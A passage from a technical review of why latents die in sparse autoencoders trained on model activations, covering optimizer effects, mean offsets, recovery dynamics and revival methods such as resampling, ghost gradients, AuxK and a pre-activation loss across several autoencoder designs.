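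The account fits both of Nanda's observations, though Anthropic presents it as a hypothesis in informal notes. The team concluded that the cluster is a symptom of the L1 penalty killing latents too early. TopK autoencoders have no L1 penalty, but training also lowers their latents' activations on inputs where the latents' decoder directions increase the error.

### Stale momentum and SparseAdam

Adam does not use the latest gradient g directly. It keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

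$$m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow 0.999\,v + 0.001\,g^2, \qquad \text{step} = \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon}.$$

Here η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. These averages keep changing while a latent is inactive, which causes problems when it fires again.

*Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (2023), a study of image classifiers with a TopK layer, calls this problem stale momentum. In its example, a neuron is active for three batches, inactive for ten and then active for two more. During the gap, m keeps moving the neuron's weights in an outdated direction, and it still contains some of the old gradient when the neuron becomes active again. In a TopK layer, training cannot correct this error if the neuron no longer reaches the top k on any input.

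The researchers trained these classifiers on CIFAR-10 and gradually introduced the TopK rule. Once the rule was fully in force, neurons kept dying under Adam and under RMSProp, which uses v but normally not m. Plain gradient descent avoided the problem. In an ordinary ReLU network, Adam and RMSProp killed up to 95% of the neurons with little effect on accuracy, while gradient descent killed none, with or without momentum.

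The results for RMSProp suggest that v causes more of the damage than m, despite the name "stale momentum". While a latent is silent, v halves about every 700 steps, so it is close to zero after several thousand. If the latent then fires in one batch with gradient g, m becomes 0.1g and √v becomes about 0.032|g|. The step is about 3.2 times the learning rate, however small g is, as long as it is well above ε. The weight keeps moving as m decays over the following steps, so that single batch moves it by a total of about 32 times the learning rate. A latent with a steady gradient would need about 32 steps to move that far.

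*Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024), a study of dying neurons in ordinary networks, also attributes the deaths to v, since it is the main difference between Adam and gradient descent with momentum. The paper suggests a larger ε, which would limit the step when v is small. This may not suit wide autoencoders, because Gao and colleagues found that gradients averaged over a batch are often so small that Adam works properly only with a very small ε. They used 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ in many of their experiments.

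SparseAdam deals with the problem by leaving a latent's weights, m and v unchanged on any step where its gradient is zero. A latent that fires again after 10,000 inactive steps still has the v it had before, so its first update is a normal size. SparseAdam cannot revive a latent that is already dead, because without a gradient the latent gets no update.

The problem should be worse in wide autoencoders. Wang and colleagues used batches of 4,096 tokens with k = 50 in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, which gives 204,800 firings per batch. With 16,384 latents, the average latent fires about 12 times per batch. With a million, it fires about once in five batches, and many latents fire far less often. This fits their finding that subspace initialization needed SparseAdam to bring the share of dead latents from 87% to under 1% at a million latents. They tuned the learning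 rate separately for Adam and SparseAdam, so a poor learning rate for Adam is unlikely to explain the difference.

Larger batches should also help, because latents then go fewer steps between activations. Gao and colleagues used 131,072 tokens per batch in most experiments, 32 times as many as Wang and colleagues. This may be one reason they saw no major benefit from tuning the decay rates of m and v.

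### The fast recovery of latents dead by TopK

Simon and colleagues studied recovery on synthetic data because it let them set γ directly. They trained autoencoders with 100 latents and k = 5 for up to 2 million steps. At γ = 20, they compared ordinary training with training with a frozen bias and training with AuxK.

Nearly all the latents that were dead by TopK came back within about 200,000 steps in all three versions. Their return follows from what happens to the live latents:

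1. At first, the latents best aligned with the mean fire on every input. Their decoder directions have unit length, so they can reconstruct a large mean only by taking large values. This raises the value a latent needs to reach the top k.
2. Once these latents have captured almost all of the mean, their values start to fall, and the threshold for the top k falls with them.
3. Latents that had positive pre-activations but never ranked high enough now reach the top k. They receive gradients and start to learn.

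The reason the values fall in the second step is less clear. Simon and colleagues say the bias comes to represent the mean, but the values also fall when the bias is frozen, so there must be another reason. Perhaps a single latent is enough to represent the mean, so the others that helped represent it can shrink.

The same fall kills some live latents by making their pre-activations negative on every input, which leaves them dead by ReLU. Simon and colleagues call this collateral death and compare the increase in the number of latents dead by ReLU with the decrease in the number dead by TopK. At γ = 8, there is practically no collateral death. The increase is 29% as large as the decrease at γ = 14, half as large at γ = 20 and about equal to it at γ = 30. AuxK prevents most of these deaths at moderate γ but not at γ = 30.

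The learning rate also affects how many latents die. At a very low rate, the threshold falls later and more gradually, so fewer latents die. At a very high rate, the threshold falls steeply and large updates push more latents below zero.

The pattern also appeared in AlphaFold 3, layer 30 of ESM3 and layer 37 of Stable Diffusion 3.5. In Stable Diffusion, the share of latents dead by TopK fell by 79 percentage points while the share dead by ReLU rose by 76. The total share of dead latents fell by only 3 points, even though most of the dictionary had moved from death by TopK, which training reverses quickly, to death by ReLU, which it reverses slowly, if at all.

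### The slow recovery of latents dead by ReLU

A latent that is dead by ReLU can recover only if its pre-activation, w_i · (x − b), rises. Its own weights w_i cannot change, so b has to move towards the mean μ, which shrinks the negative shift. In the runs with a frozen bias, the latents that started out dead by ReLU stayed dead. In ordinary training at γ = 20, the number dead by ReLU kept falling after the first 200,000 steps but had not quite reached zero after 2 million.

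The bias takes longer to approach the mean when γ is larger. At γ up to 5, it reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps. After 2 million steps, or about 8 billion training examples, it had reached about 90% at γ = 20 and only 50% to 70% at γ of 30 or more, where 75% to 90% of latents were still dead. No more than about half of the latents can start out dead by ReLU, so collateral death probably accounts for much of the rest.

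Moving b towards the mean μ also harms some latents. It raises the pre-activations of latents that point away from the mean but lowers those of latents that point towards it. Some of the lowered pre-activations are already close to zero and fall below it. The pre-activations of latents that have just died keep falling, whereas with a frozen bias they stay near zero.

Simon and colleagues give two reasons why the bias is so slow. One is scale. If a dimension is always 1000, changing a latent's encoder weight by 0.001 changes the latent's value by 1, while changing the bias by 0.001 changes the reconstruction by only about 0.001. The bias therefore has to change by 1000 to represent the offset. With γ fixed at 20, the ratio of the gradient for the encoder weight on the offset dimension to the gradient for the encoder bias grew in proportion to the length of the mean.

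To check that Adam was not responsible, they switched to SignSGD, which moves every parameter by the same amount at each step. The latents captured the mean within a few thousand steps, whatever its length. The bias reached about 60% after a million steps when the mean had length 10, and barely moved when it had length 200.

The other reason is that the live latents learn to reconstruct the mean before the bias does. Early in training, every input has a large error in the direction of the mean, which pushes the bias toward it. Within about 100,000 steps, the live latents account for the mean, and the remaining error no longer points consistently in that direction, so the bias loses most of its gradient.

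In a test of this effect at γ = 20, the bias reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps when all the weights were frozen and only the bias was trained. In normal training, it reached only 87% of the mean after a million steps.

### AlphaFold 3 and ESM3

The share of latents dead at initialization depends on γ, but the time they take to recover also depends on the length of the mean. AlphaFold 3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15 and started with the same share of dead latents, but the mean has a length of about 80,000 in AlphaFold 3 and about 500 in ESM3. This is why the share was still 98% after training for AlphaFold 3 but had fallen to 83% for ESM3.

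In the AlphaFold 3 case, the bias would learn the offset too slowly to be practical. If the offset were spread evenly over all 384 dimensions, each coordinate of the bias would have to move about 4,100 units. At a learning rate of 0.001, with each coordinate moving by one learning rate per step, that would take about 4 million steps, even if the gradient never changed direction. If the whole offset were in one dimension, it would take 80 million steps. In the three real models where Simon and colleagues tracked the bias, it had captured less than 0.3% of the mean after 100,000 steps.

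Dividing all the activations by one constant would shorten the distance without changing γ. This may partly explain why some groups that rescale their data report few dead latents without centring it. Rescaling is unlikely to be a full solution, since the bias stalled at 60% in the SignSGD test even when the mean had length 10. Gao and colleagues note that the bias's learning rate should in theory scale with the size of the activations, but in practice a very wide range of values worked. Their bias started at the geometric median, so it had little distance to cover.

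### Width, sparsity and training length

Recovery also depends on how often latents receive a training signal. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, measured this on GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather forecasting model. They used AuxK to train TopK autoencoders on one of its middle layers, with 2,048 to 16,384 latents and k from 16 to 256. The average latent fires on one input in 8 in the narrowest, least sparse autoencoder and on one in 1,024 in the widest, sparsest one.

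Dead latents took much longer to revive in the sparser autoencoders, especially the wide ones, and some autoencoders still had dead latents at the end of training. The amount of data needed for 90% of latents to be alive roughly followed a power law, with a different offset for each width. The training data covered 40 years of weather, or 2.39 billion vectors, and no vector was used twice, so the slowest runs might have recovered with more data. All the runs used the same learning rate, which may have suited some widths better than others.

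The definition of death could also matter here. MacMillan and Ouellette counted a latent as dead if it had not fired for 5 million vectors. GraphCast produces 40,962 vectors for each snapshot of the globe, and the data have four snapshots a day, so 5 million vectors cover about a month. If training used the snapshots in chronological order, a latent for a seasonal pattern could count as dead for much of the year.

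Wang and colleagues varied k in smaller steps on the attention output of layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 latents and no auxiliary loss:

| k | Dead latents | Dead share | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20,395 | 62% | 12,373 |
| 50 | 16,144 | 49% | 16,624 |
| 60 | 12,239 | 37% | 20,529 |
| 70 | 8,855 | 27% | 23,913 |
| 80 | 6,311 | 19% | 26,457 |

Doubling k slightly more than doubles the number of live latents, so the average live latent fires on about 0.3% of tokens in every row. This would be expected if latents have to fire at a certain rate to survive, but it could also be a coincidence of this layer and width. In the paper's separate series at the same layer and width, 55% of latents are dead at k = 64, compared with the roughly one third expected from this table. The cause of the gap is unclear, but the dead share can evidently vary this much between runs that appear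 to have the same settings.

The learning rate may explain some of the apparent effect of width. Gao and colleagues found that the highest rate at which training still converges is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of latents, so an autoencoder four times as wide needs half the rate. Wang and colleagues used the same settings for every width from about 16,000 to a million latents. By this rule, a rate suited to 32,768 latents would be nearly six times too high for a million, which could have contributed to the 87% of latents that were dead with plain TopK.

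Many training runs are too short for the slow kind of recovery. Wang and colleagues trained on 800 million tokens, or about 195,000 steps at a batch size of 4,096, and the standard run of Simon and colleagues has 100,000 steps. On the synthetic data with γ = 20, runs of this length are about long enough for latents dead by TopK to return, but the bias would still be far from its final value.

More training reduces the number of dead latents only if latents recover faster than they die. When Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small, the number of dead latents spiked early. It then generally fell for the rest of training if they used AuxK, started the encoder as a copy of the decoder, or did both. In the CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with Adam, neurons kept dying as training went on.

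### Lowering k gradually, and other optimizers

*Llama Scope* and the January 2025 recipe from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread both start training with many active latents and reduce the number later. EleutherAI's library, *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, has an experimental option to decrease this number, k, linearly.

Simon and colleagues warn that lowering k can also kill latents that start out alive, but they give no figures. *Llama Scope*, by contrast, adopted its schedule to get slow latents firing earlier.

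An experiment in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* suggests how both can be right. Its classifiers start with all neurons active and switch gradually to TopK. With plain gradient descent and too low a learning rate, the neurons had not moved close enough to the data by the time of the switch. Many died at once, and the number of dead neurons then stayed level. Lowering k may therefore help only if the latents have time to learn useful directions first, which depends on both the learning rate and the length of the schedule. Nobody has published a test on sparse autoencoders that varies the two together.

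*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) trains a variant of the sparse autoencoder with Muon, an optimizer that evens out the size of an update across the directions of a weight matrix. Training converged up to five times as fast as with Adam. Faster convergence does not necessarily mean fewer dead latents, because Muon cannot revive a silent latent directly. If a latent has no gradient, its row in the gradient of the encoder matrix is zero, and Muon's calculation leaves that row at zero. Muon could still help indirectly if the live latents settle sooner and leave room in the top k for silent ones.

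## Methods for reviving dead latents

An optimizer cannot revive a latent that has no gradient, so the remedies either overwrite the latent's weights or add a loss term that gives it a gradient. An added term can work on a latent that is dead by TopK, because the latent still has a positive pre-activation on some inputs. The most widely used term gives no gradient to a latent that is dead by ReLU.

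### Resampling

Bricken and colleagues overwrite dead latents at four points in training, after 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 steps. The procedure is the same each time:

1. Find the latents that have not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 random inputs.
3. For each dead latent, draw one of these inputs, x, with probability proportional to the square of its loss. An input with three times the loss of another has nine times the chance.
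4. Set the latent's decoder direction to x/‖x‖.
5. Point its encoder direction the same way, at a fifth of the average length of the live latents' encoder directions, and set its encoder bias to zero.
6. Reset Adam's running averages for all the weights that changed.

The new latent initially points toward an input that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. Its short encoder vector makes it fire only weakly at first, which limits the disturbance to the other latents. In the team's tests, this worked better than either doing nothing or giving dead latents new random weights.

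Resampling takes little extra compute. The 819,200 inputs amount to 100 training batches, so the four rounds add about 400 forward passes to a run of 1 million steps. However, each round causes a sudden spike in the loss, and training diverges if the rounds come too often. Bricken and colleagues do not explain the spikes. A possible cause is that all the dead latents restart at once, and with a bias of zero, each may fire weakly on many inputs.

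The schedule also leaves the last 900,000 steps, or 90% of the run, without resampling. A latent that dies in that period will probably stay dead, so many of the 4% of latents that were dead at the end may have died after the last round. Bricken and colleagues say that too many training steps seem to increase the number of dead latents, as do a high learning rate, small batches and repeated data.

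Gao and colleagues resampled four times per run in their ReLU baselines on GPT-2 small, and the baselines ended with few dead latents. But by January 2024 Anthropic was reporting that very large autoencoders could easily have more than half their latents dead despite resampling.

### Ghost gradients

The same notes introduced ghost gradients as a replacement. The method runs the autoencoder a second time with only the dead latents, here defined as those silent for 2 million tokens, and trains them to reproduce the residual r = x − x̂. In this second pass an exponential replaces the ReLU:

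$$\hat r = \sum_{i\ \text{dead}} e^{z_{\text{pre},i}}\,d_i, \qquad s=\frac{\|r\|}{2\,\|\hat r\|}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ghost}} = c\,\|r - s\,\hat r\|_2^2 .$$

The factor s scales the dead latents' combined output to half the length of the residual. The factor c makes the new term equal in size to the ordinary reconstruction loss. Both factors are constants in the gradient computation.

The exponential and its slope are positive everywhere, so even a latent with a negative pre-activation has a gradient. Because the combined output is always too short, the gradient tends to raise the dead latents' pre-activations. It also turns their decoder directions towards the residual.

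Anthropic found few dead latents with ghost gradients, and often none. At an equal number of live latents, the autoencoders were at least as good as those trained with resampling. The second pass roughly doubles the computation, so it is worthwhile only if half the latents would otherwise die. In that case, an autoencoder of half the width with ghost gradients takes about as much computation as a full-width one without them and has as many live latents.

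In February 2024, Anthropic reported a bug that had marked every latent as dead for the first part of training, so that all of them received ghost gradients. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. Ghost gradients had been a big improvement on one-layer models, but they made little difference in initial experiments on larger models, and the team said it did not understand well when they help. In March, Anthropic listed earlier changes that no longer brought meaningful improvements after bug fixes and other adjustments, and it later linked to that update from its older notes on ghost gradients. By April, Anthropic had stopped using both ghost gradients and resampling.

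The interpretability team at Google DeepMind replicated the method and found it worse than resampling. Multiplying the ghost term by the fraction of latents that are dead made it competitive, though not clearly better, and the team kept resampling as its default. The change makes sense because the factor c makes the original ghost term as large as the reconstruction loss even if only one latent is dead. With the change, the term shrinks as latents recover.

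### AuxK

AuxK keeps the idea of training dead latents on the residual and drops most of the machinery. On each input, Gao and colleagues take the 512 dead latents with the largest pre-activations, call this set D, and add their error in reconstructing the residual to the loss with a weight of 1/32:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat x\|_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\|r-\hat r\|_2^2, \qquad \hat r=\sum_{i\in D} z_i\,d_i .$$

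AuxK applies TopK to the dead latents alone, so they do not compete with the live ones. Anthropic later described AuxK as a variant of ghost gradients. The two methods differ in the activation function, the number of dead latents used and the weight of the auxiliary loss, which in AuxK does not scale with the main loss.

AuxK adds only about 10% to the computation, because the autoencoder has already calculated every pre-activation for the main loss. At very large widths the AuxK loss was occasionally NaN, and the researchers set it to zero on those steps to keep the training run from collapsing.

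Gao and colleagues usually set the number of dead latents per input to a power of two near half the activation dimension. They report that training is not very sensitive to this number or to the auxiliary term's weight of 1/32. Adam likely explains the insensitivity to the weight. A dead latent's encoder gets its gradient only from the auxiliary term, and Adam divides each gradient by its recent size, so halving the weight barely changes the step.

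AuxK begins to act on any latent that has not fired for 10 million tokens, the limit for counting it as dead, so this limit also sets an approximate floor on firing rates. In a sample of 15 million tokens, Gao and colleagues did not see the separate cluster of very rarely firing latents that Bricken and colleagues had found. They add that some latents may still fire less often than this floor because of AuxK's low weight.

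### Tied initialization

Tied initialization makes each encoder direction parallel to the matching decoder direction at the start of training, but doesn't keep them parallel afterward. Bricken and colleagues found that trained encoders are not the transpose of their decoders, because latents with similar decoder directions develop encoder directions that are further apart, which reduces how often they fire on each other's inputs.

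Tying the encoder and decoder directions helps in the first training steps, when the reconstruction is poor and the residual r is therefore close to x − b. If a latent fires, x − b has a positive component along its encoder direction, and with tied directions also along its decoder direction d_i. The latent's output then reduces the error, as long as its value is not too large. If the directions are unrelated, d_i · r is negative about half the time, and in those cases the gradient lowers the latent's value.

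The difference between tied and unrelated decoder directions is considerable at large widths. For example, if the activations have 768 dimensions and an autoencoder selects the top 32 of 2 million random latents for each input, the selected encoder directions have a cosine of about 0.15 or more with x − b. A tied decoder direction has the same cosine, while an unrelated one typically has a cosine within 0.04 of zero.

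Tied initialization requires no extra compute, and Gao and colleagues found that it also substantially improved reconstruction in an autoencoder with about 131,000 latents. But it does not correct a mean offset, because the encoder directions are still random.

### OpenAI's ablation on GPT-2 small

Gao and colleagues tested AuxK and tied initialization, separately and together, on autoencoders with 2 million latents and k = 32, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. With neither method, up to 90% of the latents were dead. They attribute most of the reduction in dead latents to combining the two methods, and report that AuxK removes almost all dead latents by the end of training.

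A short window cannot explain the 90%. Over 10 million tokens, the autoencoder produces 320 million firings, or about 150 per latent on average.

A mean offset is not a plausible explanation either. Gao and colleagues generally start the bias at the geometric median and mention no exception for the ablation, so the runs with 90% dead latents almost certainly started with centred activations. Simon and colleagues also give GPT-2 as an example of a model with γ below 1, which means it has little offset to remove.

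Tied initialization changes what a latent writes into the reconstruction but not which latents fire on the first batch, because the encoder directions are random either way. Any latents it saves must therefore be ones that would otherwise have died, or failed to recover, during training. The early spike in dead latents does not show when they stopped firing. No latent can count as dead until 10 million tokens have passed, about 76 batches in this setup, so a latent that was silent from the start would appear in the same spike.

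Width may also cause latents to die. Simon and colleagues trained an autoencoder on GPT-2 with 8,192 latents and k = 64, and none were dead. The autoencoder in OpenAI's ablation has 256 times as many latents and activates half as many per token, so its average latent fires about once in 65,000 tokens instead of once in 128. A latent that receives so few updates has little chance to learn a useful direction before others take over its inputs. The two studies used different layers and training settings, and the ablation covers only one width, so we can't tell from this comparison how many of the deaths are due to width alone. Uneven variance could also leave some latents unused from the start.

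### A penalty on inactive latents

In January 2025, Anthropic published a recipe for JumpReLU autoencoders with another kind of term, called the pre-act loss. Where AuxK asks what the reconstruction lacks, this term simply raises the pre-activation of any latent that is below its threshold. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L}_P = \lambda_P \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\theta_i - z_{\text{pre},i}\big)\,\|d_i\|,$$

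where θ_i is the latent's threshold. Anthropic sets λ_P to 3 × 10⁻⁶.

Anthropic's own formula uses the latent's output z_i instead of the pre-activation. As written, it would give an inactive latent's encoder no gradient through the ordinary slope of JumpReLU, because the latent's output is fixed at zero. The loss would mainly lower the threshold and shorten the decoder vector. The name of the loss and the version in *Sparse but Wrong* both suggest that Anthropic meant the pre-activation.

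With the pre-activation in the formula, the upward push is λ_P‖d_i‖ no matter how far the latent is below its threshold. It acts on every inactive latent on every input, including healthy latents that just don't fire on that input. λ_P has to be so small because most latents are inactive almost all the time, and a stronger push would make them fire where they shouldn't.

Anthropic calls the loss extremely helpful against dead latents, but gives no percentages and says it did not test every part of the recipe separately. Several other parts work in the same direction:

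- The starting values of the encoder biases leave roughly 10,000 latents active on each input at first.
- The sparsity penalty starts at zero and rises over the entire run, not just the first 5% as in the April 2024 recipe.
- The encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder multiplied by d/n. This should keep the initial reconstruction from growing with width. In April 2024, Anthropic had noted that the reconstruction loss at initialization rose as its autoencoders became wider.

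The Kempner Institute's *Handling Dead Codes in SAEs*, a documentation page for the Overcomplete software library, describes a simpler, related loss. This method subtracts the average pre-activation of the dead latents from the training loss, with a coefficient of 0.0001 to 0.001, and works with any sparsity rule. It counts a latent as dead if it has not fired in the current batch. In a batch of 4,096 inputs, a healthy latent that fires once in 100,000 inputs has a 96% chance of being silent, so the method pushes its pre-activation up in nearly every batch. The documentation warns that too high a coefficient can create spurious latents, and suggests lowering it to zero once the number of live latents has settled.

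### Why AuxK cannot reach a negative pre-activation

AuxK applies a ReLU to the dead latents before it reconstructs the residual. The gradient for a dead latent's encoder direction is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}}{\partial w_i} = -\tfrac{2}{32}\,\big(d_i\cdot(r-\hat r)\big)\;\mathbf{1}[\,i\in D \text{ and } z_{\text{pre},i}>0\,]\;(x-b).$$

If a latent's pre-activation is negative, the latent adds nothing to the auxiliary reconstruction and its gradient is zero, as in the main loss, even if it belongs to D. When fewer than 512 dead latents have positive pre-activations on an input, latents that output zero fill the remaining places.

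The table compares how strongly each loss acts on a dead latent at three pre-activation values. Each number is the factor that depends only on the pre-activation, and excludes any scaling shared by all dead latents.

| Pre-activation | AuxK, if the latent is in D | Ghost gradients | Pre-activation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.14 | 1 |
| −50 | 0 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 1 |

AuxK nevertheless reduces the number of latents dead by ReLU, because it prevents collateral death. It gives latents that are dead by TopK a gradient while their pre-activations are still positive, which keeps many of them above zero when the activation values fall. At γ between about 10 and 20, this can determine whether the autoencoder recovers. The bias learned the mean offset at nearly the same speed with and without AuxK at every γ Simon and colleagues compared, from 8 to 50, contrary to their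 initial suspicion that AuxK helped the bias learn it.

AuxK no longer works at γ of 30 or more because the drop is too steep for it to hold latents above zero. Simon and colleagues add that most of the latents dead by ReLU were dead from the start, so preventing new deaths matters less. But by their formula, the share of latents that start out dead by ReLU rises only from about 42% at γ = 20 to about 44% at γ = 30, which explains little of the difference. A better explanation is that AuxK fails to prevent collateral death and the bias also learns much less of the mean at γ = 30.

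In one of their experiments, on synthetic data with γ = 40 and only 100 latents, AuxK took some 800,000 steps to bring the number of dead latents down to about the level that centring achieved. In the much wider autoencoders at the same γ, AuxK left most latents dead at all but the highest learning rate. So AuxK can revive latents at a high γ, but this can take longer than an ordinary training run.

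### Other methods at high γ

Ghost gradients also fail to prevent the deaths caused by a mean offset. Simon and colleagues found this in ReLU autoencoders trained with four strengths of the L1 penalty, where ghost gradients did prevent some of the deaths caused by a strong penalty. They conjecture that an offset pushes pre-activations so far below zero that the exponential used in ghost gradients, and with it the gradient, becomes too small to have much effect.

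The factor s in Anthropic's version of the method complicates this conjecture, because it enlarges the dead latents' combined output to half the length of the residual, however small that output was. If all dead latents were at −50, the scaling would cancel the tiny exponentials, but it cannot cancel differences between latents. A latent at −10 has an exponential about 10¹³ times as large as one at −40, so it would take nearly all of the signal. Ghost gradients might then work on the least negative latents and leave the rest where they are.

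In extreme cases the conjecture holds even with the scaling. The mean activation in AlphaFold 3 has a length of about 80,000 across 384 dimensions, so a random encoder direction typically shifts the pre-activation by about 4,000. In 32-bit arithmetic, the exponential of any number below about −104 is exactly zero, and no scaling can restore it.

Resampling can revive latents that receive no gradient, but it may give them poor directions. If γ is 15 and the activations are not centred, two random inputs typically have a cosine above 0.99, because both consist almost entirely of the mean. Latents copied from such inputs would be near-duplicates that fire on every input. They would still count as alive, so the share of dead latents would make the dictionary look better than it is.

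The pre-activation loss is the only one of the added losses that acts at full strength on a latent far below zero. It is also a dead latent's only gradient, and Adam scales each step by the recent size of the gradient, so the small λ_P hardly reduces the step. At Anthropic's default learning rate of 0.0002, a weight of −0.01 on a large constant dimension could rise to zero in about 50 steps. But because a dead latent is inactive on every input, its average push is along the average activation, and all dead latents move in that same direction. The loss doesn't depend on what the reconstruction lacks, so the ordinary loss has to separate the latents once they fire. Simon and colleagues do not list this loss among their JumpReLU settings, so their results don't show how well it works at high γ.

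Centring removes the offset before any of these methods is applied. Whitening and subspace initialization similarly address in advance the problem of activations confined to few directions.

### Use in 2026

AuxK, or a loss modelled on it, is the most common revival method in the 2026 studies of dead latents, including those by Naihin and Stambler, Li, and Simon and colleagues. Simon and colleagues also keep ghost gradients as an option for ReLU autoencoders.

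The choice of revival method depends partly on the sparsity rule. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, using AuxK for the BatchTopK ones and Anthropic's pre-activation loss for the JumpReLU ones. A TopK rule creates many latents that are positive but never selected, and these are the latents AuxK can train.

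## Dead latents across types of sparse autoencoder

When trained on the same activations, ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders have all ended with few dead latents under some settings, and nearly every design has ended with many under others. Comparisons on the same activations are more useful here than comparisons between papers, where the subject model, layer and data also differ.

### Tuned baselines on GPT-2 small

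Gao and colleagues compared TopK with three other designs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small:

- ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty.
- Gated autoencoders, which decide which latents are active in one step and compute their values in another. This keeps the L1 penalty from shrinking the values.
- ProLU autoencoders, which set every pre-activation below a positive threshold to zero, much as JumpReLU does.

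These three designs generally had about as few dead latents as TopK, or fewer.

The team put a lot of effort into these baselines. It trained the ReLU autoencoders for eight passes through 6.4 billion tokens, and tried four learning rates and five penalty strengths. The Gated and ProLU autoencoders got six passes. All of them had four rounds of resampling, spaced either 12,500 or 25,000 updates apart, so the last round in the ReLU runs would have come by about update 100,000 of 390,000. Nothing revived dead latents during the remaining three quarters of training, so few can have died in that time.

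Every design in this comparison had some protection against dead latents, which for the TopK autoencoders was AuxK. The comparison therefore shows that all four designs can keep their latents alive with protection, but not which would lose the most without it. The figure of up to 90% dead latents without safeguards comes from TopK autoencoders with 2 million latents, and that experiment did not include the other designs.

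### ReLU and JumpReLU under a mean offset

A large mean offset also causes dead latents in JumpReLU autoencoders. Simon and colleagues trained these with 8,192 latents and a target L0 of 64, to match their TopK runs. Centring reduced the share of dead latents from 62.8% to zero on DINOv2-L and from 67.7% to zero on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Without centring, at least 76% of the latents in a TopK autoencoder on the same Stable Diffusion layer became dead by ReLU during training.

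The two JumpReLU figures also show that the offset continues to kill latents during training. The thresholds start at 0.001, so the autoencoder initially behaves almost like a ReLU one. With zero biases and random encoder directions, at most about half the latents can be dead at the start. At least 13% of the latents on DINOv2-L and 18% on Stable Diffusion must therefore have died during training, and centring prevented those deaths as well.

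On Evo 1 and AlphaFold 3, centring brought the share of dead latents in JumpReLU autoencoders to zero only because the autoencoders stopped being sparse. Their L0, the number of latents active per input, was above 640, more than ten times the target. AlphaFold 3's activations have only 384 dimensions, so the autoencoder trained on them used more latents per input than an exact reconstruction needs.

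Simon and colleagues conclude that a learned threshold cannot hold the target sparsity on these inputs and that TopK's hard limit is necessary. Another possible reason is that their training settings rarely give the thresholds a gradient. Each threshold gets a gradient only from pre-activations that fall within a window 0.001 wide around it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used the same width, but they rescaled the activations. Simon and colleagues did not, and in AlphaFold 3 a centred pre-activation has a standard deviation of roughly 270 at the start of training, so only about one in 700,000 would fall inside the window. With 4,096 inputs per batch, each threshold would get a gradient about once in 170 updates, which may not be often enough to control L0. Rescaling the activations or widening the window would test this.

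Sparsity is also hard to match in the ReLU runs. The team tried four L1 strengths from 0.0001 to 0.1 and kept the run with L0 closest to 64, but for several models with a large offset, no run came near 64. A higher L0 usually means fewer dead latents, so a ReLU autoencoder can look better than a TopK one simply because it is less sparse.

### Five designs on synthetic data

With synthetic data, researchers can match the sparsity and know what the latents ought to represent. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate 768-dimensional activations by adding up an average of 34 directions from a fixed set of 16,384. Some directions can be active only when a more general one is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The researchers trained five designs with 4,096 latents each on 200 million samples, at L0 values from 15 to 45 and with five random seeds per setting.

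| Design | Protection against dead latents | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | penalty rises over the first third of training | no problem |
| JumpReLU | none named | few |
| BatchTopK | AuxK | more at L0 = 15 |
| Matryoshka with BatchTopK | AuxK, or a version adapted to the design | many more at L0 = 15 |
| Matching pursuit | none | none at any setting |

The two designs with an auxiliary loss had the most dead latents, so an auxiliary loss does not guarantee a low count. A mean offset is an unlikely cause, because a rough calculation from the firing rates gives a γ well below 1 for these data.

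Chanin and Garriga-Alonso counted dead latents over a million samples and found that the "dead" ones still fire occasionally, but far too rarely to show up in a window of that size. Even the rarest direction is active in about one sample in 2,000, or some 500 times in the window, so a latent that tracked it would count as alive. The dead latents therefore can't be explained as representing rare concepts, as they might be in a language model. The researchers suggest that the autoencoders have settled into poor solutions that training does not escape.

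The Matryoshka autoencoders have to reconstruct each input with the first 128 latents alone, then with the first 512, the first 2,048 and finally all 4,096. Ordinary AuxK trains every dead latent to reduce the full autoencoder's reconstruction error. This is the wrong target for a dead latent among the first 128, because the error is much larger when those latents are used alone. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore gave each group its own auxiliary loss, based on the reconstruction error at that stage. This reduced the number of dead latents, most clearly at low L0, but did not eliminate them.

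The similar autoencoder that Pach and colleagues trained on CLIP's final embedding had almost no dead latents, so the nested design doesn't always cause them.

Matching pursuit has no separate encoder. It selects the latent whose decoder direction best matches the input, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what is left, for k steps in total. This removes one of the usual obstacles to a dead latent's recovery, because a latent that points towards what the reconstruction still lacks will fire at the next step. Matching pursuit had no dead latents and the best reconstruction of the five methods, but it identified the true directions poorly.

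The JumpReLU result is also relevant to the trouble with AlphaFold 3. Here the window around the threshold was 1.0 wide, on activations whose coordinates are typically about 1 in size, and a controller adjusted the penalty throughout training to reach the target L0. JumpReLU reached that target, and few latents died.

### Aligned training

*Aligned Training* changes how the encoder and decoder relate. It starts from the alignment score, the dot product w_i · d_i of a latent's encoder and decoder directions. In public autoencoders for Pythia-70M, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the latents fall into two groups, one well aligned and the other with scores near zero. The researchers regard the second group as artifacts of training.

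Their method fixes the score at 1 for every latent. Training adjusts a free vector A_i instead of the encoder direction itself, which the autoencoder computes as

$$w_i = A_i + \frac{1 - A_i\cdot d_i}{\|d_i\|^2}\,d_i .$$

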